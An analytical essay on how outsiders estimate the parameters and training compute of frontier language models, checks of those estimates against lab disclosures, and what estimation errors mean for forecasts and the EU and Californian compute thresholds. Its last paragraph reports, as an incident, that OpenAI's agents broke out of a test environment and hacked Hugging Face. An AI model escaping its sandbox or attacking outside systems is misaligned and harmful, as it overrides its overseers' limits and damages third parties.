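| Utilisation | 70% margin | 85% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 810 billion | 410 billion |
| 40% | 1.1 trillion | 540 billion |
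| 60% | 1.6 trillion | 810 billion |

Nesov's 650 billion fits within this range, but so would a model twice as large. Nesov points out in backslashN's thread that a model half the size would probably fit the same margins if utilisation were about 30% instead of the 60–70% originally assumed. An analyst therefore can't tell from the price whether the model is large and efficiently run or small and inefficiently run.

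A price cut is just as ambiguous. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.1 and $5 for Opus 4.5. It could have made the model smaller, moved it to better chips or accepted a lower margin.

### What does speed reveal?

A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to read its parameters from memory. On a single chip:

time per token ≥ parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

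An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. The chip must read all of them for each token, so it needs at least 4.8 milliseconds per token and can write at most about 210 tokens per second for one customer. Providers lower the cost by serving many customers at once, since the chip can reuse each parameter it reads for all of them.

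Splitting the model across more chips shortens the reading time, but the chips have to exchange results several times in each layer, which adds a delay. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that this delay grows with the square root of the number of chips. Beyond a certain point, adding chips makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, Erdil's simplest formula gives a maximum of about 240 tokens per second, on about 26 H100s. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 150.

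That is reasonably close, but the error grows when an analyst uses the formula to infer size from speed. An outsider who saw 150 tokens per second and knew only the number of layers and the format could conclude that the model had at most about 240 billion parameters, 3.4 times the true number. Maximum speed falls roughly with the cube root of size, so a small difference in speed corresponds to a large difference in size.

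Providers can also speed up output by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check them in one pass. Nesov assumes this triples the speed. For a sparse model, speed is also weak evidence about active parameters. Different tokens need different experts, so a provider serving many customers at once has to read nearly all the experts on each pass.

Erdil used both price and speed to estimate the size of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI served it at 100–150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil compared these figures with the estimated cost of running smaller versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour. GPT-4o seemed to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion total parameters, though this estimate could be off by up to a factor of two.

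Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters. This guess depended more on the assumed profit margin, because even the original GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters, might have broken even at Sonnet's speed and price.

### How large a model fits in linked chips?

All of a model's parameters have to be in memory, including the experts that a particular token doesn't use. Providers try to fit a model within one group of chips joined by very fast links, or at most a few groups. A standard H100 server has eight chips with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while a GB200 rack has about 14 terabytes.

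Nesov assumes that half of the memory holds parameters, at half a byte each, and the rest holds the customers' conversations. One GB200 rack can then hold about 14 trillion parameters. If a model is spread over several racks, each token has to pass through them in turn. At 80 tokens per second, with three tokens produced on each pass, a pass can last at most 37.5 milliseconds. Each rack needs 12 milliseconds to read its parameters, and reading the conversations takes another 12 in total, so the model can use at most two racks.

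| System | Racks or servers | Limit on total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 racks | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 1 | 20 trillion |

At one byte per parameter, all of these limits would be half as high.

This check can be a reason to reject the square-root formula's estimate. Nesov estimates that a leading lab could have used 2×10^26 FLOP to pretrain a model for release in 2024. For that much compute, the formula gives 530 billion active parameters and about 4.2 trillion in total, more than three times what two H100 servers can hold. Nesov concludes that the leading models of 2024 must have been much smaller than compute-optimal, or else slow and expensive.

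The check is much weaker for 2026 models on Nvidia's newer racks, because the limits are so high. Amazon's chips are more restrictive. A group of 64 linked Trainium 2 chips has about 6 terabytes of memory, and half of that holds 3 trillion parameters at one byte each. Nesov's total for Opus 4 comes from this calculation.

The limits also depend partly on cost and demand. Nesov predicted that OpenAI would have to keep a smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until enough of the new racks were running, but that xAI might be able to serve a 6-trillion-parameter model sooner because it had fewer users. DeepSeek has shown that a provider can spread a model's experts over separate groups of chips, although Nesov doubts that this would work well for the largest models.

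### Can test scores stand in for compute?

Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute without information about a lab's hardware. It collects the scores of models with known compute on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score. To test the method, Epoch leaves out some scores and checks that the estimates remain reasonable.

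The main weakness is that better methods also raise scores, so a distilled model, or one with unusually good data, will look as if it took more compute than it did. To limit this error, Epoch based its estimates for the leading models of 2024 only on models trained at least about as efficiently as Llama 3. The result is also an estimate of compute, so an analyst who wants parameters still has to assume a value for k.

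Researchers can't use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are themselves inferred from benchmark scores. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, but its methods are so good that the model scores as well as a typical one trained with 3×10^26. Epoch's method would record 3×10^26. On a graph of scores against compute, the model would sit exactly on the curve, and the graph would not show the lab's threefold advantage. Adding many such models would make compute seem to predict scores better than it really does. Epoch labels these estimates in its database and recommends excluding them from such studies.

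### Counting what a model knows

A model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the year a little-known museum opened, the way it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, so it has to have stored the fact in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate a model's total parameters from its score on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 downloadable models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in total parameters. Total parameters predicted the scores of sparse models better than active parameters did.

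Li's 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, so the interval is 1.5 to 15 trillion.

The first version of Li's paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This mostly helped small models, which guess wrongly more often, so it flattened the curve relating score to size and made a high score imply a larger model. The critics also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems gave about 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5, but they warned against trusting that number too. Li replied that different reasonable choices gave anything from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and that the method couldn't yet reliably measure closed models. The current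 version of Li's paper no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 of the questions.

Refusals can also make a model look smaller than it is. Without extended reasoning, Li's estimates for successive Opus models are 892 billion parameters for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall after 4.6 to the later models declining to answer more often, and treats the estimates as lower bounds. With extended reasoning, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is 1.6 trillion, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.1 trillion. Nesov's total of 3 trillion is inside that interval, though almost twice the central estimate.

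### Four estimates of GPT-4o

These checks are most useful when they don't share assumptions. Estimates based on price, speed and memory don't depend on how many chips a lab used for training or for how long, but they require a guess about which chips run the model. Price-based estimates also depend on utilisation and the cost of a chip-hour, so an analyst who is wrong about a lab's hardware may make related mistakes in both the original estimate and the price check. Benchmark-based estimates don't use information about the lab's hardware unless the analyst adjusts the result to fit the lab's known resources, as Epoch sometimes does. Li's method doesn't require information about the hardware or k.

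GPT-4o is a model for which several methods give an answer.

| Starting point | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's 2×10^26 FLOP for a 2024 model, k = 120 | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion |
| Epoch's 3.8×10^25 FLOP, k = 120 | 230 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Erdil's price and speed | – | 200 billion (100–400 billion) |
| Li's knowledge questions | – | 390 billion (120 billion–1.2 trillion) |

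(The last row converts GPT-4o's score of 65.4% using Li's current curve. On the same curve, GPT-4's score gives about 620 billion, roughly a third of the 1.8 trillion that Erdil uses, so the method may run low for OpenAI's older models.)

Both totals from the square-root formula are above the ranges in the last two rows, so GPT-4o was probably smaller than a compute-optimal model. If it was a dense model with 200 billion parameters, 3.8×10^25 FLOP would have trained it on about 32 trillion tokens, a little less than Alibaba disclosed for Qwen 3. To use 2×10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have needed about 170 trillion tokens, and several times more if the model was sparse. Epoch's lower compute estimate is much easier to reconcile with a model of that size.

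## How did the estimates fare when they could be checked?

Checking an outside estimate requires a figure from the developer, which labs rarely provide. DeepSeek published almost everything about the training run for its V3 model. Anthropic has given an upper limit that covers most of its 2026 models. OpenAI has published no compute figure for GPT-5, so the best check on early expectations for it is a later, better-argued estimate.

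| Model | Figure suggested by hardware or past trends | Evidence about the model itself | Weak step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | A fleet of about 50,000 chips | A run on 2,048 chips | Assuming that a whole fleet trains one model |
| GPT-5 | About 10^27 FLOP | Probably less than GPT-4.5 took | Assuming that each version takes 100 times more compute |
| Claude Opus 4 models | 3×10^26 FLOP | Probably under 10^26 FLOP | Guessing the chips used and the number format |

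### How could DeepSeek have 50,000 chips and use 2,048?

DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3 describes a sparse model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, the company used 2,048 H800 chips for just under 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

These numbers fit together. The counting formula gives:

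6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

At 2,048 chips, 2.8 million chip-hours is about 57 days. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the run achieved about 33% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek did much of the training in FP8. A third of the BF16 peak is ordinary for a large run, which makes the reported chip-hours believable. DeepSeek released the model for download, so anyone can count the parameters, but the token count and the hours are the company's own figures.

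*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tested whether standard formulas would have predicted DeepSeek's V3 training run. The formulas gave 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, both 10–12% too low. The close match was partly luck, because the calculation took DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from dense models, and applied it to all 671 billion of V3's parameters. That gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the real number. Using only the active parameters would have given 0.7 trillion, a twentieth of what DeepSeek used.

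The figure of 50,000 came a month after the paper and covers chips used for more than training. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, and most of the others were H20s, some still on order. heise online's total of about 60,000 includes 10,000 older A100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The two kept them in several places and used them for trading, research and inference as well as training.

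Both numbers can therefore be right. The V3 run used about 4% of the estimated fleet for eight weeks, or 0.6% of the chip-hours that the fleet could supply in a year. An analyst who knew only the fleet's size and assumed that all of it trained V3 for those eight weeks would have overestimated the number of chips 24-fold. The error in compute would have been smaller, about 12-fold, because the estimated fleet included H20s, which have only about 15% of an H100's peak speed. Some people repeated the estimate as "50,000 H100s", which would make the error in compute larger. Patel and colleagues point out this mistake.

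Many others made the opposite mistake in January 2025 and took $5.6 million to be the cost of the whole effort. DeepSeek had warned in its paper that the costs "only include the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leave out earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues compare the mistake to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the product. They put the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the cost of the run. That total is an outside estimate covering several years and two companies, so the ratio is a poor guide to what V3 cost to develop. But anyone who had estimated the size of the fleet from the cost of the run would have been far too low.

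Patel and colleagues also argue that DeepSeek left the compute out of its paper on R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, because the figure would have revealed a larger fleet of chips. This is speculation. Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 20% as much compute as V3's pretraining, which would not have required more chips than the V3 run did, although generating synthetic data could have used additional compute.

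### Was GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5?

Expectations for GPT-5 came mostly from the trend in training compute, which OpenAI had increased roughly 100-fold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. If GPT-5 had continued the trend, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A hundred times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 would be twice that. Outsiders expected the model to be correspondingly impressive. One non-technical observer had assumed that it would feel like as big a jump as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (*Notes and updates on GPT-5*).

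People should have been cautious, given the amount of hardware required. At 40% utilisation in BF16, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 290,000 H100s. That is three quarters of the computing capacity Epoch estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024, a few months before it would have had to start the run.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The following month, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that the model had broken the trend. Until about September 2024, most developers put around 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into the later stages. New methods for training reasoning models then made the later stages far more productive. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that these methods let a developer cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later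 training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training using the new methods.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI was behind Anthropic in coding and lacked the time, data and chips to experiment at that scale. So OpenAI pushed the later stages of training as far as it could on a smaller model.

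Both sides of this comparison are estimates. Epoch calls it "very likely" that GPT-4.5 took more compute but gives no figure for GPT-5, and outsiders' figures for GPT-4.5 differ widely:

| Basis of the GPT-4.5 estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Test scores (Epoch, mid-2025) | 6.4×10^25 |
| Ten times GPT-4, from the version number | 2.1×10^26 |
| 100–200 times DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 | 3–6×10^26 |

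The last row comes from *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong discussion that estimates about 3×10^24 FLOP of pretraining for each of the two Chinese models. Epoch's cost figures don't narrow the range much. Epoch uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining in an illustration, but suggests in a footnote a total slightly below the $500 million it estimates for Grok 4. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation in BF16, those amounts would buy between 1.4×10^26 and 3.6×10^26 FLOP.

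The strength of Epoch's conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on which of these figures is right. Epoch also says that most of the best models released since GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6×10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 used close to that amount and the lowest figure for GPT-4.5 is correct, the two models used about the same compute. If GPT-4.5 used 2×10^26 FLOP or more, which seems more likely, Epoch's conclusion is fairly safe. Either way, GPT-5 almost certainly used far less than 10^27 FLOP.

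The trend's predictions failed because it reflected OpenAI's choices when pretraining was the best use of extra compute. OpenAI's budget and number of chips kept growing after that stopped being true.

Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but hasn't said how much compute they used. The losses it published in November 2026 offer some indirect evidence. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, gives losses of 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That drop is about four times as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Larger runs could explain the change, but so could better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still)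 not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would settle the question.

### What did Anthropic disclose on 4 December 2026?

The disclosure came during a debate over using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki (2026) had proposed this on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also published OpenAI's losses. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's losses, a list of reasons not to rely on loss alone, and a point about compute.

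Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN quotes him as writing that "[i]n many cases they used considerably less". According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a model's training compute is now a weaker guide to what it can do than its loss is. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, and without slowing its research, as AI makes that research more productive. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL still take a great deal of it.

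McCandlish made the same statement on X that day and added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He then clarified that the figure includes RL and the rest of post-training. RL can take as much compute as pretraining, so if the figure had covered only pretraining, a model with a reported 9×10^25 FLOP could have taken nearly 2×10^26 in total. According to IT之家, McCandlish also expects capabilities to improve faster as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

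Neither man gave a figure for any particular model. A run "under 10^26" could have taken 9×10^25 FLOP or 10^25, and at the same number of tokens per parameter, the larger run would produce a model with three times as many parameters. They didn't give the number format either, so the limit can't be converted into a definite amount of chip time.

"Most" is the more important qualification. Anthropic's largest 2026 models are Mythos and Fable, but it also released several Opus models and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, so the statement could be true even if every Mythos and Fable model took more than 10^26 FLOP. In backslashN's thread, Nesov thinks they probably did, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov thinks the models most likely to be under the limit are Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

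The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model, the strongest that the company uses in-house, has a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the best model available to customers. The disclosure places no limit on how much compute the November model took.

There is some support for Kaplan's explanation in the figures that 机器之心 took from the charts. (The index is Anthropic's own combination of many tests.)

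| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Strongest internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Opus is the smaller and cheaper line, yet Opus 5.5, from September, had a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5.1, from August. An outsider who inferred training compute from performance would have estimated more compute for Opus 5.5 than for Fable 5.1. Nesov suspects that Opus 5.5 benefited from new pretraining methods that came too late for the first Fable. The evidence for this is indirect, since a smaller model can also improve by training longer on more text.

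### Which public estimates were too high?

McCandlish didn't name the estimates he had in mind. Nesov had published figures for particular Claude models, and revised them within a day.

| Model | Earlier estimate (FLOP) | After the disclosure (FLOP) | Covered by "most"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 series | 3×10^26 in FP8 | About 7.5×10^25 | Probably |
| Fable 5.0 | – | 3×10^26 in BF16, tentatively | Probably not |
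| A larger model planned for 2027 | 6×10^27 in FP8 | 1.5×10^27 in BF16 | No |

If the 2026 Opus 4 models are under the limit, Nesov's first estimate was too high by at least a factor of three. An error of that size is unsurprising for a closed model, since even Epoch's "Confident" label allows for a factor of three.

Reasoning from a lab's fleet can still give estimates consistent with the disclosure. The shares used earlier for a hypothetical lab can be applied to Anthropic, which had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 by Epoch's estimate. Suppose Anthropic kept a fleet of that size throughout 2026, used 60% of it for R&D, and used 10% of the R&D share for final runs at 40% utilisation. It would then have had about 9×10^26 FLOP for final runs that year. If the largest model took half and ten others shared the rest equally, the largest would have used about 4.5×10^26 FLOP and each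 of the others about 4.5×10^25. Most of the models would be well under 10^26 and one would be far above it, which is compatible with everything Anthropic said. Anthropic's fleet actually grew during the year, but even with twice the compute, the ten smaller models would stay just below 10^26.

The mistake that the disclosure exposes is treating an ordinary release as if it were the lab's largest run.

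### What did Nesov change?

Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models changes four assumptions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100e) | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |
| *Resulting pretraining compute* | 3×10^26 FLOP | About 7.5×10^25 FLOP |
| *Resulting active parameters* | 650 billion | 450 billion |
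| *Resulting training tokens* | 77 trillion | 27 trillion |

The first two changes each halve the compute, but neither would have been enough alone, because half of 3×10^26 is 1.5×10^26. Nesov had assumed FP8 partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while older chips are only twice as fast. This suggested the industry was moving to the shorter format.

The other two changes affect the size. If Nesov had cut the compute to a quarter and kept 120 tokens per parameter, the square-root formula would have given about 320 billion active parameters, half the original. But at Anthropic's prices, a model that small would fit the expected profit margin only at about 30% utilisation. Nesov settled on a compromise between a somewhat smaller model and somewhat lower utilisation. With 60 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 456 billion:

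√(7.5×10^25 ÷ (6 × 60)) ≈ 4.56×10^11

A fourfold cut in compute therefore reduced the estimated number of active parameters by only about 30%. The estimated total may not have fallen at all, since Nesov's usual eight-to-one ratio gives 3.6 trillion parameters, compared with 3 trillion in the original guess.

The revised estimate requires a more plausible amount of training text. It needs 27 trillion tokens, less than the 36 trillion that Alibaba disclosed for Qwen 3, whereas the original needed more than any developer has reported using. But Nesov had one new fact and four assumptions to adjust, so many other combinations would fit just as well. For example, Anthropic could have used the same amount of compute by running all 50,000 chips in BF16 for six weeks instead of three months. Kaplan's statement is therefore good evidence against the original estimate but only weak evidence for the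 revised one.

It is also unclear which Opus model the new figures describe, and a single estimate for "Opus 4" does not account for differences between releases. If Anthropic resumes pretraining on older models, as Nesov suspects, each release in a series adds to the compute of the last. Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, and Opus 5.0 may have used less compute than Opus 4.8 despite its higher version number.

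### How did people react?

backslashN, whose post started the thread, called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make progress in algorithms public, on the reasoning that anyone with enough chips to exploit it would be under supervision. If frontier models need less compute than its supporters assumed, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the conclusion that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

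Nesov was less worried. The limit applies to most Claude models, but the most dangerous capabilities may first appear in those it doesn't cover. Even with the new methods, Nesov expects a model as good as Fable 5.0 to need about 10^26 FLOP, and one as good as Fable 5.2 to need more.

Other readers focused more on the losses than on the FLOP. 机器之心 quotes Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the AI education company DAIR.AI, who welcomed both labs' openness but warned that loss does not capture the improvements from large-scale RL.

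### Do the errors usually lean upward?

In these cases, estimates of a single model's training compute tend to be too high. This is expected, because an analyst who starts from a company's chips begins with the most compute the company could use, then multiplies by a series of fractions. Omitting a fraction or setting it too high always raises the result. The clusters that companies announce are also their largest, so outsiders hear much more about the top of the range than about ordinary training runs.

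The sample of checks is also biased. DeepSeek and Anthropic both published low figures, which made them look efficient. A lab that had used far more compute than outsiders guessed, and had little to show for it, would have less reason to correct the estimates, and no such case is publicly known.

Underestimates are easier to find for money and computing capacity. Anthropic had exceeded the press forecast of its 2026 computing costs by the end of September, and Epoch's count of working chips at Abilene was a third too low for several weeks. Both errors came from using outdated information while the company was growing quickly. Growth affects estimates of a single model much less, because its training compute is fixed once training ends.

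Epoch's first estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25 FLOP, is the most likely underestimate for a single model. If the model took 2×10^26 FLOP or more, Epoch's figure was less than a third of the true amount. Epoch based the estimate on test scores rather than hardware, and GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size, which would have made its compute look too small. OpenAI hasn't published a figure, so the estimate can only be compared with other estimates.

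The overestimates might be particular to Anthropic if, as McCandlish believes, the company trains more efficiently than its peers. Transformer reports one piece of evidence for this from 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". But GPT-4.5 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet on Anthropic's own index, even though, as 机器之心 notes, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's only as the public could use them.

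Other evidence suggests that the pattern is wider. Epoch made its remark that most leading models took less than three times GPT-4's compute in September 2025, more than a year before Kaplan's post, and the remark covered OpenAI's o3 as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch explained that the models with the most training compute were often not the best ones. Based on that observation, one would have expected most of the 2026 Claude models to take less compute than the record-setting runs. McCandlish's complaint about public estimates is fair to Nesov's figure for Opus 4, but less so to Epoch's.

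The case for lowering estimates is therefore reasonably good for any lab's ordinary releases but much weaker for its largest model. Nesov cut the estimate for Anthropic's planned 2027 model from 6×10^27 to 1.5×10^27 FLOP, the same factor of four as the cut to the Opus 4 estimate. The 2027 model is meant to be larger than Fable, and Anthropic has postponed its pretraining until January 2027, so the 4 December disclosure gives no direct evidence about it.

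## What do errors in these estimates do to forecasts and compute-based laws?

Forecasters and legislators rely on many of the same compute estimates as competitors do. One bad estimate does them little harm. But if most estimates for recent models are too high, forecasters will overstate how fast training runs are growing and understate how fast methods are improving, and legislators may set a legal compute threshold too high to cover the models they had in mind.

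### Growth trends and model counts

The central forecast in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. If every estimate behind that trend were three times too high, the growth rate would still be right, but training runs would reach any given size about nine months later than forecast.

Errors distort estimated growth rates more if they are larger for recent models, which is likely, because developers published more about older ones. If the estimates were right at the start of a three-year period and three times too high at the end, growth that looked like 4.6-fold a year would really be 3.2-fold. Over ten years, the same error would matter much less, and the true rate would be 4.1-fold.

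Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. The trend follows the largest runs, which may be among the exceptions, so this statement doesn't show that the trend is this far off.

Epoch forecasts the number of models above a threshold by starting with the size of the largest run. It then assumes other models will fall below the largest by about as much as they have in the past, and that the number of notable models will keep growing. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many stay near the frontier.

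| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 |
| Median | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 |

A nine-month delay would cut the median for the start of 2027 from 30 to about 14, still within the range of the scenarios. For the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

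Nobody outside the labs can check these forecasts properly, because many models are too close to the threshold to classify. If Epoch estimates that a model took 2×10^26 FLOP, and errors are equally likely in either direction, the chance that it actually took less than 10^26 is about 15% for an estimate labelled "Confident", 31% for "Likely" and 37% for "Speculative". The chances are higher if estimates tend to be too high. Epoch also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run, but a regulator might count them separately.

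### How much progress comes from better methods?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in raw compute and improvement in methods. They can measure the overall pace without knowing anything about hardware. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of benchmark results grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it covers as in the two years before. But to divide that progress between compute and methods, forecasters need to know how much compute the models took.

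Suppose that effective compute, which counts better methods as extra operations, grew 30-fold in a year. If raw compute grew 5-fold, methods improved 6-fold (30 ÷ 5), but if it didn't grow, they improved 30-fold.

| Growth in raw compute | Improvement in methods | Methods' share of progress (on a log scale) | Time until a 3×10^26 FLOP model can be matched with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 32% | 3.1 years |
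| 5-fold | 6-fold | 53% | 1.9 years |
| 2-fold | 15-fold | 80% | 1.3 years |
| None | 30-fold | 100% | 1 year |

Overestimating compute growth therefore means underestimating progress in methods. The 2026 essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better methods account for around 60% or 80% of progress. In this example, those shares would mean raw compute grew about 4-fold or 2-fold, respectively. That twofold difference is no larger than the errors outsiders make about individual models.

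The split between growth from raw compute and growth from better methods matters most for predicting what would happen if companies ran short of chips or money. If raw compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 6-fold a year in one case and 30-fold in the other. But researchers need compute to find better methods, so the split is somewhat artificial and both figures are probably too high for a real shortage.

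A competing lab that overestimates the compute used to train Claude may conclude that it needs more chips, when it actually lacks Anthropic's methods.

### Who has to report under the European and Californian laws?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP. New York uses the same threshold, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

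| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Who is covered | Providers of models above the threshold | Developers that have trained, or started training, a model above the threshold |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish information about new frontier models, report critical safety incidents |
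| Extra duties | – | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework |

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. A guide in the National Law Review advises companies to analyze for themselves whether the law applies to them. They can use their own records, so an outsider's mistaken estimate doesn't change anyone's legal duties. But it can affect where legislators set the threshold and which companies a regulator questions.

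The figures and estimates from earlier sections show how much depends on the threshold:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 models, Nesov's revised guess | 7.5×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 models, Nesov's original guess | 3×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 3 | About 3×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

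Nesov's revised estimate puts the Opus 4 models below California's threshold instead of above it. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any larger model, such as one of the Fable series, but the duties for each frontier model wouldn't cover Opus 4.

The laws also differ in which compute they count. The EU includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which American rules haven't always done. If a model took 9×10^24 FLOP to train and synthetic data added 25%, the total would be 1.1×10^25, just over the EU's threshold.

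### What can a regulator learn from hardware?

Hardware evidence can show which companies are able to train a model above a compute threshold. At 40% utilisation in BF16, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s and about 43 MW of IT power. A company that has never had access to anywhere near that much hardware is unlikely to have trained such a model. A large lab needs only a small part of its fleet for such a run, so regulators have to ask the company which of its models crossed the threshold.

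Lowering the threshold makes outside checks harder. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 2,900 H100s and 4 MW. A cluster that small would be easy to miss in a satellite image or to hide among a cloud company's other customers.

The cloud company is in a better position to check, because its billing records show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. It may still not know whether the customer was training one model, training ten or answering users' questions. Even a developer's own figure has a margin of error. The European Commission asks for estimates within 30%, so a model reported at 9×10^25 FLOP could be on either side of California's threshold.

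### Should the threshold be 10^26 or 10^25?

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish argues that a 10^26 threshold misses some highly capable models, because many recent gains came from better methods rather than more compute. He also thinks regulators should consider not only the size of a single run but also what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

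McCandlish cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of what the higher threshold misses. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A lower compute threshold might not have made it reportable, because SB 53 also limits reports to certain kinds of serious incident.

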